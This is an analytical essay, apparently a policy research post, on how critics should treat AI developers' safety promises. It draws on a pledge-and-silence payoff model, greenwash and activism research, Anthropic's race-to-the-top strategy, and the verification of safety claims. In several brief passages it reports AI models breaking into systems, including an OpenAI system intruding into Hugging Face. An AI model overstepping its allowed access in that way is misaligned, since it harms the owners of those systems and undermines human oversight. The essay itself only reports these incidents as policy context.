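Opponents of the race have used the developers' warnings against them. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they called an "unlawful path to disaster", and quoted leading figures from all five companies on the dangers. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic had asked in June for the option to slow or pause frontier development. Five months later, the midterm elections favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to a headline in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Many things besides Anthropic's warnings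 could explain the result, including the summer's break-ins by AI models. But voters' support for regulation would be surprising if the company's reputation had greatly reassured them.

The race might also go on at much the same speed without Anthropic. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have their own money and staff, and none of them needs Anthropic's approval. Anthropic said in June that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". CAIS, however, claims that Anthropic's work on coding has advanced self-improvement more aggressively than any other developer's. If so, the race would probably be slower without Anthropic. That would be a reason to blame Anthropic for what it builds, and the same reason would apply equally to a company with the same coding models and no interest in safety.

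Some people accept parts of both cases. According to Albergotti, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to deal with the dangers but would have preferred that nobody was working towards superintelligence.

### Evidence that could settle the question

To justify harsher treatment on legitimacy grounds, critics have to show that Anthropic's reputation increases total support for the race, not just that it moves staff, money or goodwill to Anthropic from other developers. They also have to subtract any support that its warnings take away. Nobody has published an estimate of the support gained or lost, but researchers could collect useful data.

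| Group | Sign of added support for the race | Data that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Recruits who would have refused to work for any other frontier developer | Their other job offers, and surveys of people who declined or left |
| Investors | Money that would not have gone to another AI company | Shareholders' other holdings, and rivals' share prices after Anthropic's safety announcements |
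| Legislators | Support for weaker rules after contact with Anthropic | Successive drafts of bills, and interviews with staff in offices that did and did not receive its advice |
| Safety organisations | Less criticism of AI developers after receiving money linked to Anthropic | Public statements before and after each grant, compared with those of similar groups without one |
| The public | Less support for stopping the race | Survey experiments |

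The founders' donations could provide a good test of whether grants make organisations quieter. If they do, organisations that receive the new money should become less critical of Anthropic than similar ones that don't. Researchers would need to record each group's views beforehand, because donors may choose groups that already like Anthropic.

A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups and give everyone the same short account of companies racing to build superintelligence. The second group would also read about Anthropic's safeguards, and the third about its safeguards and warnings. Researchers would then ask everyone whether they supported a law to stop all the companies, because a question about Anthropic alone would measure only whether people prefer it to its rivals.

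Suppose 50% of the first group supported the law, 44% of the second and 57% of the third. This would mean that the safeguards made the whole race more acceptable, as the critics say, but that the warnings more than reversed the effect. Anthropic would then do most to legitimise the race when it advertised its safeguards without warning about the danger.

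## What happens if broken promises are punished and silence is not

People can punish Anthropic for breaking a promise by no longer trusting it, buying from it or working for it, in the hope that it will keep the next one. But Anthropic can also avoid punishment by promising less, or nothing. How a developer responds depends on how much it gains from making a promise, what it must give up to keep the promise, and how people treat rivals that never made one.

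### A model of pledging and silence

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to pledge that it won't release a model until outsiders have tested it. Five quantities affect its choice:

- B is the benefit of making the pledge, such as new recruits, customers and goodwill from regulators.
- c is the cost of keeping it, such as sales lost while the tests run.
- p is the probability that someone catches the developer if it breaks the pledge.
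- H is the harm the developer then suffers from angry customers, staff and critics.
- S is the cost of staying silent, for instance because some customers insist on a pledge.

A developer that pledges and keeps its word gets B − c. If it pledges and breaks its word, it gets B − pH on average, and if it stays silent it gets −S. So it will pledge if B + S is greater than the smaller of c and pH, and it will keep the pledge if c is less than pH.

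The table uses B = 10, c = 15 and p = 0.5. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Penalty (H) | Cost of silence (S) | Pledge and keep it | Pledge and break it | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | −5 | 2 | 0 | Pledge and break it |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | −10 | 0 | Stay silent |
| 16 | 6 | −5 | 2 | −6 | Pledge and break it |
| 40 | 6 | −5 | −10 | −6 | Pledge and keep it |

When the penalty for a broken promise is 16, the developer gains by promising tests it won't arrange. Raising the penalty to 40 stops the false promises, but the developer then promises nothing and still doesn't arrange any tests. As long as silence goes unpunished, no penalty for breaking the pledge will make this developer keep it, even if every breach is caught, because keeping it costs 15 and brings in only 10. If only silence is punished, the developer makes the pledge and breaks it. It keeps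 the pledge only when breaking it and staying silent both carry heavy penalties.

The heavy penalty still does some good when silence goes unpunished. A silent developer misleads nobody, and a legislator who might have relied on its pledge knows that a law is needed. Some developers would also behave better. If outside testing cost 8 instead of 15, the developer would keep its pledge under a penalty of 40 and still gain 2. Under heavy penalties, developers therefore tend to make promises that cost little to keep. Anthropic's narrower unilateral commitments of 2026 fit this pattern, though the company gave other reasons for them.

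The model leaves a lot out. A real developer may not know in advance what keeping a promise will require, and it can word a promise vaguely or revise it later. Some of the people who run it may care about safety for its own sake, so it might arrange tests without promising any.

The model also leaves out honest failure. Suppose trying to keep a different pledge costs 5, and a developer that tries hard has a 20% chance of failing anyway. With B and p as before and a penalty of 40, its expected loss from being caught in an honest failure is 4, so pledging is worth 10 − 5 − 4 = 1. If the penalty rises to 60, the expected loss is 6 and pledging is worth −1, so a developer that intended to keep its word would do better to say nothing.

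### Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash

Oil companies faced a similar choice over climate change. BP often advertised its efforts to reduce global warming, and campaigners at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave it a mock award for "Best Greenwash". Exxon, which was loudly sceptical about climate change, attracted less attention from campaigners. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) uses this contrast to introduce an economic model of how companies respond when campaigners punish them for hypocrisy. The paper defines greenwash as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record while withholding the bad.

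The company in their model has two activities, each of which is an environmental success with probability r and a failure otherwise. When the manager has to report, he knows how each activity turned out with probability θ. He can publish or withhold what he knows, but he can't lie. Investors then value the company based on what he published and what they infer from any gaps. If he reports a success and leaves out the other activity, a campaigner investigates and, if he was hiding a failure, may catch and punish the company.

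The manager has a difficult decision only when he knows of one success and one failure. If there is no penalty, he publishes the success and hides the failure. If the expected penalty is larger than anything he could gain this way, he publishes both results when r is below 1/(2 − θ) and neither when r is above it.

Suppose a success is worth 10 to the company, a failure is worth nothing, and θ is 0.5, which puts the dividing line at two thirds. A company with an 80% chance of success is above the line. If its manager publishes both results, investors value its two activities at 10. If he says nothing, Lyon and Maxwell's formulas give a value of about 12.7, because investors expect good results from this company and think the manager may not have the results yet. The penalty therefore makes him say less. A company with a 40% chance of success would be worth only 5 if it stayed silent, so the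 penalty makes its manager say more, and he publishes both results.

Developers that promote themselves as safe may be tempted to stay silent about bad results. If people assume that Anthropic is careful, they may interpret its silence about a test generously, but a disclosed failure would shock them. A developer with a poor reputation has less to lose by publishing mixed results.

Lyon and Maxwell also suggest a remedy, which is to raise θ. If it rises to 0.9, the dividing line moves to about 91%, and the better company publishes both results too. Investors now assume that the manager knows what happened, so they treat silence as a sign of bad news. Companies can raise θ by adopting an environmental management system, a set of procedures that includes measuring their own impact. Managers in the model have no reason to want one, because it removes their excuse for silence, so Lyon and Maxwell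 see a case for public policies that encourage such systems. The equivalent for AI would be standard tests that everyone knows a developer has run. The developer could still refuse to publish the results, but people would take that as a sign that the results were bad.

Lyon and Maxwell's model is about choosing which facts to publish, so it fits a selective system card better than a pledge to pause. They also assume the campaigner follows a fixed rule, but real critics can notice that companies have gone quiet and start asking about it.

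### Evidence that companies hide their goals

Some companies do keep quiet about their good works. Lyon and Maxwell cite the researcher John Peloza's interviews with corporate social responsibility managers. Many worried that publicity would look self-serving, and many reported little or no self-promotion. Lyon and Maxwell also cite Magali Delmas, who found that many American companies chose not to adopt ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information.

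In 2022 South Pole, a climate consultancy, surveyed more than 1,200 companies and reported that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based targets for cutting emissions. People call this "greenhushing". Fear of criticism is an obvious explanation, but a company might also stay quiet because its customers don't care or because it expects to miss the target.

Investors may matter as much as campaigners. Lyon later studied "brownwashing", in which companies understate their environmental achievements because shareholders may object to the cost. According to the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, growing companies and those that needed regulators to approve new projects were more likely to exaggerate their achievements. Lyon concluded that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely". An AI developer has similar reasons to play down its safety work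 to shareholders, and Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress. That pressure would remain even if critics went easier on broken promises.

There is also good evidence that scrutiny can make companies more open. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. On average, the major oil companies then doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Exxon had little choice, but its competitors did the same. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) describes research on companies that publish many trivial environmental figures and leave out the important ones. The researchers identified scrutiny by civil society and the spread of global transparency norms as key influences on this behaviour.

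These findings are compatible with Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that companies with good prospects may go quiet, because Lyon and Maxwell expect businesses like oil companies to become more open under pressure. After the spill, people were also worried about the whole industry, so a company could not avoid attention by making no promises. Critics of AI developers could try to create the same situation.

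### Whom activists target

The evidence suggests that activists often choose targets for reasons other than how badly a company behaves. If they mostly went after the companies that behaved worst, silence would offer little protection.

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, tested whether a good reputation protects a company from boycotts by making people more forgiving, or instead attracts activists. They studied boycotts in the United States between 1990 and 2005, and found that companies were more likely to face one if they had better reputations or had made more announcements about social responsibility in the previous six months. They suggest that a responsible image creates expectations, which make any lapse more noticeable, and that activists choose well-regarded companies because targeting them brings more publicity.

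Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the research for Jotwell, found the result about announcements troubling because responsible companies would come under pressure to do even more, while irresponsible ones would have little reason to improve. But she also mentions the possibility that such announcements are a poor guide to conduct and that activists know this, in which case they might be choosing the right targets. King and McDonnell's result can't show which explanation is correct, because they counted what companies announced and did not measure how well the companies behaved.

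Boycotts can cost companies money even if customers ignore them. Kellogg School of Management describes another study by King, which covered 133 boycotts that targeted 177 companies and appeared in five national newspapers. The companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the first announcement. If a boycott continued, they fell by an average of 0.7% for each day of national media coverage. A 0.5% fall from Anthropic's listing value of about $1.5 trillion would be about $7.5 billion, though its investors might react differently.

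The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child used trade journals to record which of 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies anti-sweatshop activists targeted each year from 1993 to 2000, according to Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). Studying a single industry makes it easier to compare targets with companies that activists left alone. Nearly all the large clothing companies could have faced credible accusations of benefiting from sweatshops, but activists targeted only 40 of the 151.

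Size was one of the main reasons activists targeted a company. Among companies of similar size, those known for heavy advertising or successful branding had more than twice the odds of becoming a target. A good reputation in the business world multiplied the odds by nearly 2.5. For example, Liz Claiborne, a well-regarded fashion company, faced scrutiny over its suppliers in Central America. Activists ignored Tultex, a struggling sportswear company, although one of its suppliers in Mexico ran a dark, cramped factory where wages and hours were similar to those at a nearby factory that made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Once activists had targeted a company, they were also more likely to target it again.

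Bartley and Child found no clear separate effect from having a charitable foundation or from appearing in an index of socially responsible companies. Their evidence that activists punish virtue is weaker than King and McDonnell's, perhaps because a new announcement attracts more attention than a foundation that has existed for years. If AI developers are like clothing companies, Anthropic would get a lot of criticism for being large and famous even if it had promised nothing, so giving up its promises would protect it less than the model implies.

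A company's response to earlier criticism may also affect whether activists target it. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), which draws on activists' dealings with 300 large companies over fifteen years, argues that activists are most likely to target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to them, and least likely to target those in between. Zach Stein-Perlman chose Anthropic for his list of requests partly because he expected it to listen. If the paper's argument applies to AI, a developer could attract less attention by politely ignoring its critics than by answering or attacking them.

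None of these studies shows that attacks on companies that made promises led others to stop making them. The danger is plausible, but fear of attack may matter less than other reasons for saying little, such as pressure from shareholders. Developers have not gone silent since Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026. OpenAI and xAI, among others, signed a new voluntary agreement in September.

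### Penalties that do not reward silence

Critics can avoid most of the problem by penalizing developers mainly for what they do. Under this common standard, two developers that each release a model without outside testing should lose the same customers and face the same questions, whether or not they promised to test. A developer that had promised to test would face an extra penalty for misleading people.

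The extra penalty should be large enough to make keeping a promise better for the developer than breaking it. But on average it shouldn't leave a developer that breaks a promise worse off than a silent rival that did the same thing. In the model, pH should be greater than c but no greater than B + S. When silence is free, no penalty satisfies both conditions in the original example, because c is 15 and B is 10. When silence costs 6, any penalty above 30 and up to 32 satisfies both. With a penalty of 31, the developer gets −5 for keeping its word, −5.5 for breaking it and −6 for saying nothing.

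A penalty of 40 would also make this developer keep its word, but breaking it would then leave the developer much worse off than staying silent. That could discourage developers from making promises if they worry about trying to keep them and failing.

Even a penalty of 31 is fair only on average. Half the developers that break their promises escape the penalty, and the rest lose far more than a silent rival. If outsiders caught every breach, a penalty of 15.5 would be enough, and no developer would end up worse off than if it had stayed silent. Critics who want to be fair to developers that make promises should therefore prefer better detection to harsher penalties.

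Nobody can measure these quantities precisely for a real developer. A rough substitute is to take away what the developer gained from the promise. Recruits can stop believing its assurances, and governments can stop accepting its pledges in place of rules. A silent rival never had these advantages, so the developer's loss of them doesn't put the rival ahead. Employees who gave up other careers because of the promise may be owed more than the developer gained. The developer should still pay them, because it owes that debt to particular people, but critics could then hold back on further punishment.

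#### Making silence more expensive

The most direct way to discourage silence is to ask every developer the same question and publish which ones refuse to answer. The Future of Life Institute's index partly does this, since it also grades developers that never signed the White House commitments. Researchers could go further by scoring every large developer against the same list and noting separately which of them had promised to follow it.

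Incidents are a good time for critics to question all developers. After an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they could have asked every frontier developer to search its own test records for similar attacks, as Anthropic did, and to reply by a set date. If the replies had been published in a list, readers might have been less inclined to think that a developer that had not looked was safer than one that had looked and found something.

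Large customers can make specific answers a condition of a contract, and legislators can require developers to answer on some subjects. Developers may respond with promises too vague to break, which critics should treat as no better than silence.

#### Giving credit for kept promises

Credit works best when it comes after the developer has kept its word. The institute's index gives some credit for signing joint commitments, which raises the benefit of promising (B) whether or not the signatory follows through, and so makes a false promise more attractive. In the model, if B rises from 10 to 16 while the penalty stays at 16 and silence carries no penalty, keeping the pledge is worth 1 and breaking it is worth 8.

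Suppose critics, customers and regulators instead give an extra 6 only to a developer that can show it kept the pledge. If the penalty is 40 and silence is not penalized, keeping the pledge is worth 1, silence is worth 0 and breaking the pledge is worth −10. The developer now keeps the pledge without any pressure on silent companies. Critics would have to spend some of their time on promises that were kept, and journalists may have little interest in covering those.

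Critics should also go easier on a developer that tried hard and reported its own failure. For example, Anthropic ran a round of tests three days late. If critics had treated the delay as harshly as secretly skipping the tests, the company would have had little reason to tell anyone. A developer that hides a failure should face a much heavier penalty, partly because hidden failures are harder to catch.

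#### Objections

Nobody controls the total penalty for a broken promise. One journalist may respond proportionately to a late test, but if fifty others write about it too, the developer may still conclude that promising was a mistake. Bartley and Child found that activists return to earlier targets, which makes this more likely. The best an individual critic can do is check whether rivals that made no promise have done the same thing and, if they have, say so in the same article.

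Some critics might not mind if developers stopped making promises. They could argue that voluntary pledges mainly help companies put off regulation, so legislators would act sooner without them. If they are right, driving developers into silence is much less of a worry. But California and New York passed laws requiring safety frameworks after companies had published their own. Legislators might have found it harder to require something that no company had tried.

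## The race to the top and how it is meant to work

Anthropic justifies building AI despite its worries about the technology by arguing that rivals will copy its safety practices, a strategy it calls the race to the top. If the strategy works, critics who pressure Anthropic into silence could make other companies' models more dangerous too. If it fails, Anthropic loses much of its justification for taking part in a race it considers dangerous.

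### Six steps

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei described the strategy as "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market-like forces to spread them. He denied that it means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He has to defend the claim that Anthropic's existence makes AI less risky overall.

Amodei's main example of a market-like force is recruitment. He says many of the people Anthropic has hired chose it because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few people have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

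The strategy has six steps, and each needs something different:

1. *Stay at the frontier.* Anthropic's models must be good enough that rivals and governments pay attention, and the company must not speed up the race by more than its influence is worth.
2. *Adopt a safer practice at a cost.* The practice must reduce risk, and Anthropic must be able to afford it.
3. *Make it visible.* Outsiders must be able to tell that Anthropic follows the practice and that others don't.
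4. *Let others reward it.* Enough customers, recruits and legislators must care about the practice to act differently because of it.
5. *See rivals copy it.* Rivals must find that they cannot get the same reward more cheaply.
6. *Fix it in law.* Legislators must impose the practice on companies that would never adopt it voluntarily.

If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time. However, a practice that gets no further than the second step still makes Anthropic's own models safer.

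Amodei admits that the first step involves a "real tension", because a leading company can push its rivals harder to improve but also accelerates the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Thezvi responds that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top, and that it could encourage the race to the top without leading. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has made the best case for leading, which is that a proposal to slow down is more credible from a company that is winning.

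Another reason to worry about the first step is that Anthropic, by keeping up with OpenAI and Google, may help keep the race close. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies gain more from cutting corners when their competitors are close behind.

The fourth step is weakest with customers. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system any more than airline passengers can inspect the software that flies the plane. Many of the harms also fall on people other than the buyer. A company that buys a model with poor safeguards against biological weapons is in no more danger from an attack than anyone else, so it has little reason to pay extra for stronger safeguards. It may even prefer weaker ones, since strict filters also block legitimate work.

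Recruits can compare employers more easily, but Thezvi worries that those who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise its practices, leading the companies they turn down to overestimate how much such practices matter to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

In October 2026, someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 19 October, Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue and posted his list of nine complaints. Amodei replied two days later in a long post on X, which more than 800,000 people had viewed by the time Constantin (2026) wrote about it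 in *I take responsibility*.

Thezvi reproduces both lists. Amodei called four items ordinary business: the computing deals, two items about using AI in AI research, and a team designing Anthropic's own chips. The next two were the February rewrite of the RSP and the separate compliance framework, which Calvin said contained nothing binding on internal use of models. Amodei said the company had needed flexibility. He took responsibility for the last three: the letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins, a comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill. His November footnote contradicts the second-place comment.

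Amodei said that many of the things Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top. This is true of the chips and computing deals, which Anthropic needs to stay at the frontier. But a company that cared only about growth would have made the same investments, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from them about whether Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic can use the strategy to excuse nearly any spending on more powerful models unless it says in advance how much acceleration would be too much.

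His own list consisted of choices that he said had cost the company money or put it at risk. Outsiders can check only parts of his claims.

| Choice | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for SB 53, California's AI safety law | Anthropic backed the bill publicly | That it argued for a stronger one | The law would burden rivals more |
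| Strict biological safeguards | Claude refuses some legitimate requests | How many sales this cost and how many attacks it stopped | An attack using Claude could ruin the company |
| Delayed general access to Mythos-class models | Anthropic announced Mythos in April and released such models generally in June | That it had them in February, and how much of its lead it lost | It may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone |
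| No sales to Chinese-controlled companies | The restriction is public | How much business it gave up | The restriction appeals to the American government |

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the easiest to confirm. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, from October 2025, describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that had openly backed the bill. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using regulation to hurt start-ups. That charge is weak, since the law applied only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A stronger charge is that SB 53 requires large developers to publish things that Anthropic already published, so complying took Anthropic less work than it took its large rivals.

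The restriction on Chinese-controlled companies may also have helped the business. In the statement The Decoder covered, Amodei stressed that Anthropic did not deal with Chinese state-linked firms and also mentioned its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But his list of costly choices includes a public clash with the Pentagon in February 2026, which is much harder to explain as a way of pleasing a customer.

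The Mythos delay had a clearer safety purpose. Until June, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models, and Amodei says many companies secured their systems in that time. But Constantin reports that by October Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Delaying a release gives others time to prepare, but less time if the company's competitors don't also wait.

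Amodei pointed out that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Thezvi thinks circumstances forced several of the choices and doesn't believe they were "nefarious schemes". Motives matter less here than in assigning blame, because a good practice that rivals copy reduces risk whatever the reason for it. But they help predict what the company will do when safety and profit conflict.

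Thezvi's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how hard the problem is. He thinks Anthropic looks great to anyone who believes its approach can solve the problem. But if the problem is much harder, every company could copy Anthropic's best practices and the result could still be a disaster. Some legislators agree. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who responded to Amodei's November essay by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".

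### The spread of safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best-known case of apparent copying. Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish similar documents.

The order fits Amodei's account, but it also fits other explanations. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could explain why the frameworks are alike. The British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its first AI summit, in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework just before the second. Meta and xAI published theirs in early 2025, around the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. Karnofsky says that he and METR developed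 the idea of such policies in 2023 and pitched it to people, so OpenAI may have got the idea from them.

Still, governments find it easier to ask for something that already exists. The Seoul commitments describe a document much like the RSP. Anthropic probably made frameworks spread faster, partly by giving governments an example to work from, but other companies might well have adopted them eventually without Anthropic.

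The evidence of direct copying is stronger for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving them access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. By the end of the month, the White House accord had recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The summer's break-ins by AI models had put every developer under pressure, but OpenAI was responding to a specific proposal from Anthropic.

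#### Documents and practices

A company can copy a rival's safety commitment without carrying it out. OpenAI matched Anthropic's written commitment on embedded evaluators much faster than either company could put it into practice. Thezvi calls the commitment excellent, but says neither company has given the evaluators the full access it promised. Access is expensive and inconvenient, and the companies have trade secrets to protect.

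OpenAI has probably copied some practices too. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology, with added safeguards, two months after Anthropic had activated stronger protections of its own. In September 2026 it limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to testers, much as Anthropic had limited Mythos to its partners. But OpenAI's framework already called for safeguards on models this capable, so it might have done the same without Anthropic.

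Amodei's list of Anthropic's costly choices is weak evidence that rivals copy them. As far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, and competitors use their looser biological filters to win customers from it. If rivals had copied these practices, Anthropic would no longer be at a disadvantage, so evidence that a choice still puts it at one weakens the case that the race to the top has spread that choice.

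Karnofsky used to think that companies would compete over the text of their policies and that better texts would lead to better conduct. He now expects employees who care about safety to do useful things in the spirit of a policy, and other companies to match whatever parts are visible. On this view, a practice that outsiders can't see is unlikely to spread.

### When the leader loosens its terms

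Companies can also copy a leader that lowers its standards. OpenAI's clause letting it lower its safeguards in response to a rival came six months after Anthropic's. Anyone who credits Anthropic with OpenAI's framework because the RSP came three months earlier should also be willing to blame Anthropic for OpenAI's clause, since the evidence in both cases is timing.

It is less clear whether anyone followed Anthropic when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. OpenAI's framework still contained a duty to halt development in August 2026, though the company was rewriting the framework. Karnofsky hopes rivals will adopt policies like the new RSP, including its reports on risk. He doesn't think the old kind of policy would have slowed any frontier company down significantly, so he expects little harm if companies admit this. The harm could be serious if he is wrong about even one of them.

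Anthropic can't easily claim that its good practices influence the industry but its retreats don't. If rivals copy it, loosening its rules makes their models more dangerous as well as its own, which does more damage than the same decision by a company that nobody copies. That greater harm is a reason to examine Anthropic's revisions more closely, even if every developer is held to the same standard. The same reason applies to OpenAI or any other developer whose rules rivals copy, whether or not it promotes itself as safe. A developer that deserves extra scrutiny for its influence should also get extra credit when that influence is good.

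### From practice to law

A law can bind companies that don't care about recruits or reputation. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the lowest standard a company can get away with.

In Karnofsky's experience, policymakers care enormously about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry much. Laws are therefore easier to pass when they require what companies already do, as the laws on safety frameworks in California and New York do. Neither state requires a pause, and no company had made an unconditional promise to pause and kept it. If law follows existing practice, the practices that companies find least burdensome will probably become compulsory first.

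Anthropic's leaked draft bill was a chance to ask for stronger regulation. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by Thezvi, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a compromise bill from earlier in 2026. Anthropic's version had stronger transparency rules, but it overrode more state law and gave the government weaker enforcement powers. Thezvi thought a company that exists to promote safety had no need to propose less than the existing compromise.

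Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a reasonable safety bill, which no other frontier developer had done. He thought the bill's main weaknesses were that it gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and restricted emergency shutdowns. He added that someone who took safety seriously might accept those limits if they didn't trust the president to use the powers responsibly. The bill would have let a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model, which thezvi considered a big improvement on earlier proposals.

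In November Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed, which is closer to what the critics wanted than the draft was. Anthropic says it has favoured narrow limits on state law since 2024, so the criticism may only have made it state its position more clearly. But within days of the leak the company agreed to revise the bill, which suggests public pressure can improve what a developer that promises safety asks for.

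### Costly signals and the need for verification

Rewards for good practice work only if outsiders can tell which companies follow it. Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states, which often have reason to bluff about their intentions. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains the usual solution. A sincere state makes a sacrifice so large that an insincere one probably wouldn't, so others can tell them apart.

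*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial harm. One kind, called tying hands, is a public commitment that harms the sender only if the sender breaks it. With another kind, called sunk costs, the sender accepts a loss from the start. One of the report's examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of Claude until another company had released something similar.

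Anthropic could withdraw its pause pledge, so the pledge's value as a signal depended on how much the company would lose by doing so. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew it and still had a very successful share offering. A similar pledge from any company should now reassure people less. The Mythos delay is a better signal in this respect, because Anthropic could not recover the lost months by changing a policy later.

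#### A game between two developers

Askell and colleagues use a simple game to show when companies will cooperate on safety. Each of two developers chooses to be careful or careless, and each thinks the other will be careful with probability p. Being careful is the better choice for a developer if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *a* is what the developer gets if both it and its rival are careful, *b* if only the developer is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if neither is.

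If these are worth 8, 1, 6 and 4, a developer will be careful only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will be. The table shows what happens when customers and recruits add a reward worth 2.

| Who gets the reward | a | b | c | d | Confidence in the rival needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 | More than 60% |
| Only developers that are careful | 10 | 3 | 6 | 4 | More than 20% |
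| Every developer that says it is careful | 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 | More than 60% |

If only careful developers get the reward, as the race to the top requires, they need to trust each other much less. If outsiders can't tell careful developers from those that only claim to be careful, both get the reward, and it has no effect on what they choose. A careless developer gets the same praise without the expense of being careful, so developers imitate each other's claims rather than their practices.

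The game leaves out a lot. In practice, companies can be more or less careful, and Askell and colleagues note that a company may be unable to tell whether its rival is keeping an agreement. They also suggest that companies should forgive some lapses, because a misunderstanding could otherwise lead each to trust the other less and less. Better verification would also help by showing which lapses were mistakes.

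#### Chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries show how much difference enforcement can make. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in India, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no meaningful penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. Joining gave a company a responsible image whether or not it cut its pollution.

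American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and helps them share good practices. Askell and colleagues say that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care. They suggest this may be because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

AI developers can't publish everything to prove that they are careful. CSET warns that costly signals can create conflicts between transparency, privacy and security, which is a problem for practices such as protecting model weights. The companies that actually follow such practices can be reliably rewarded only if an outsider can inspect their work and report honestly on it.

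## What outsiders can verify inside the companies

Anthropic says it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, that its filters make it hard to get help with biological weapons, and that it protects its models from thieves. An inspector with access to the company's records could probably confirm in a day that staff had run a particular test. Judging the filters would take weeks of trying to defeat them, and no inspection could completely prove the models are secure. Customers and recruits can reward a careful developer only if someone they trust can check claims like these, and so far the developers mostly decide who can check them.

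### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff ran a test | Dated logs and results for the right version of the model | Staff, and outsiders with access to the records |
| A safeguard works | Attacks by skilled testers, and records of where the safeguard was running | Anyone can attack a public model, but only insiders know where the safeguard runs |
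| Model weights are secure | Mock break-ins, access records and inspections of the computer systems | Security staff and auditors they trust |
| A safety team got the computing power it was promised | Allocation records and an agreed way to calculate the share | Managers and finance staff |
| A decision followed the policy | The policy in force that day, the evidence available and a record of the reasons | Senior staff, the board and anyone they admit |

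A log can show that a test took place, but not that it was a good one. If a mock break-in succeeds, the model weights aren't secure, but if it fails, other attackers might still get in. Records may also be useless if a company hasn't defined what it promised. Nobody told OpenAI's Superalignment team how to calculate the 20% of the company's computing power it was promised, so even an auditor with every allocation record would have had to choose how to calculate it.

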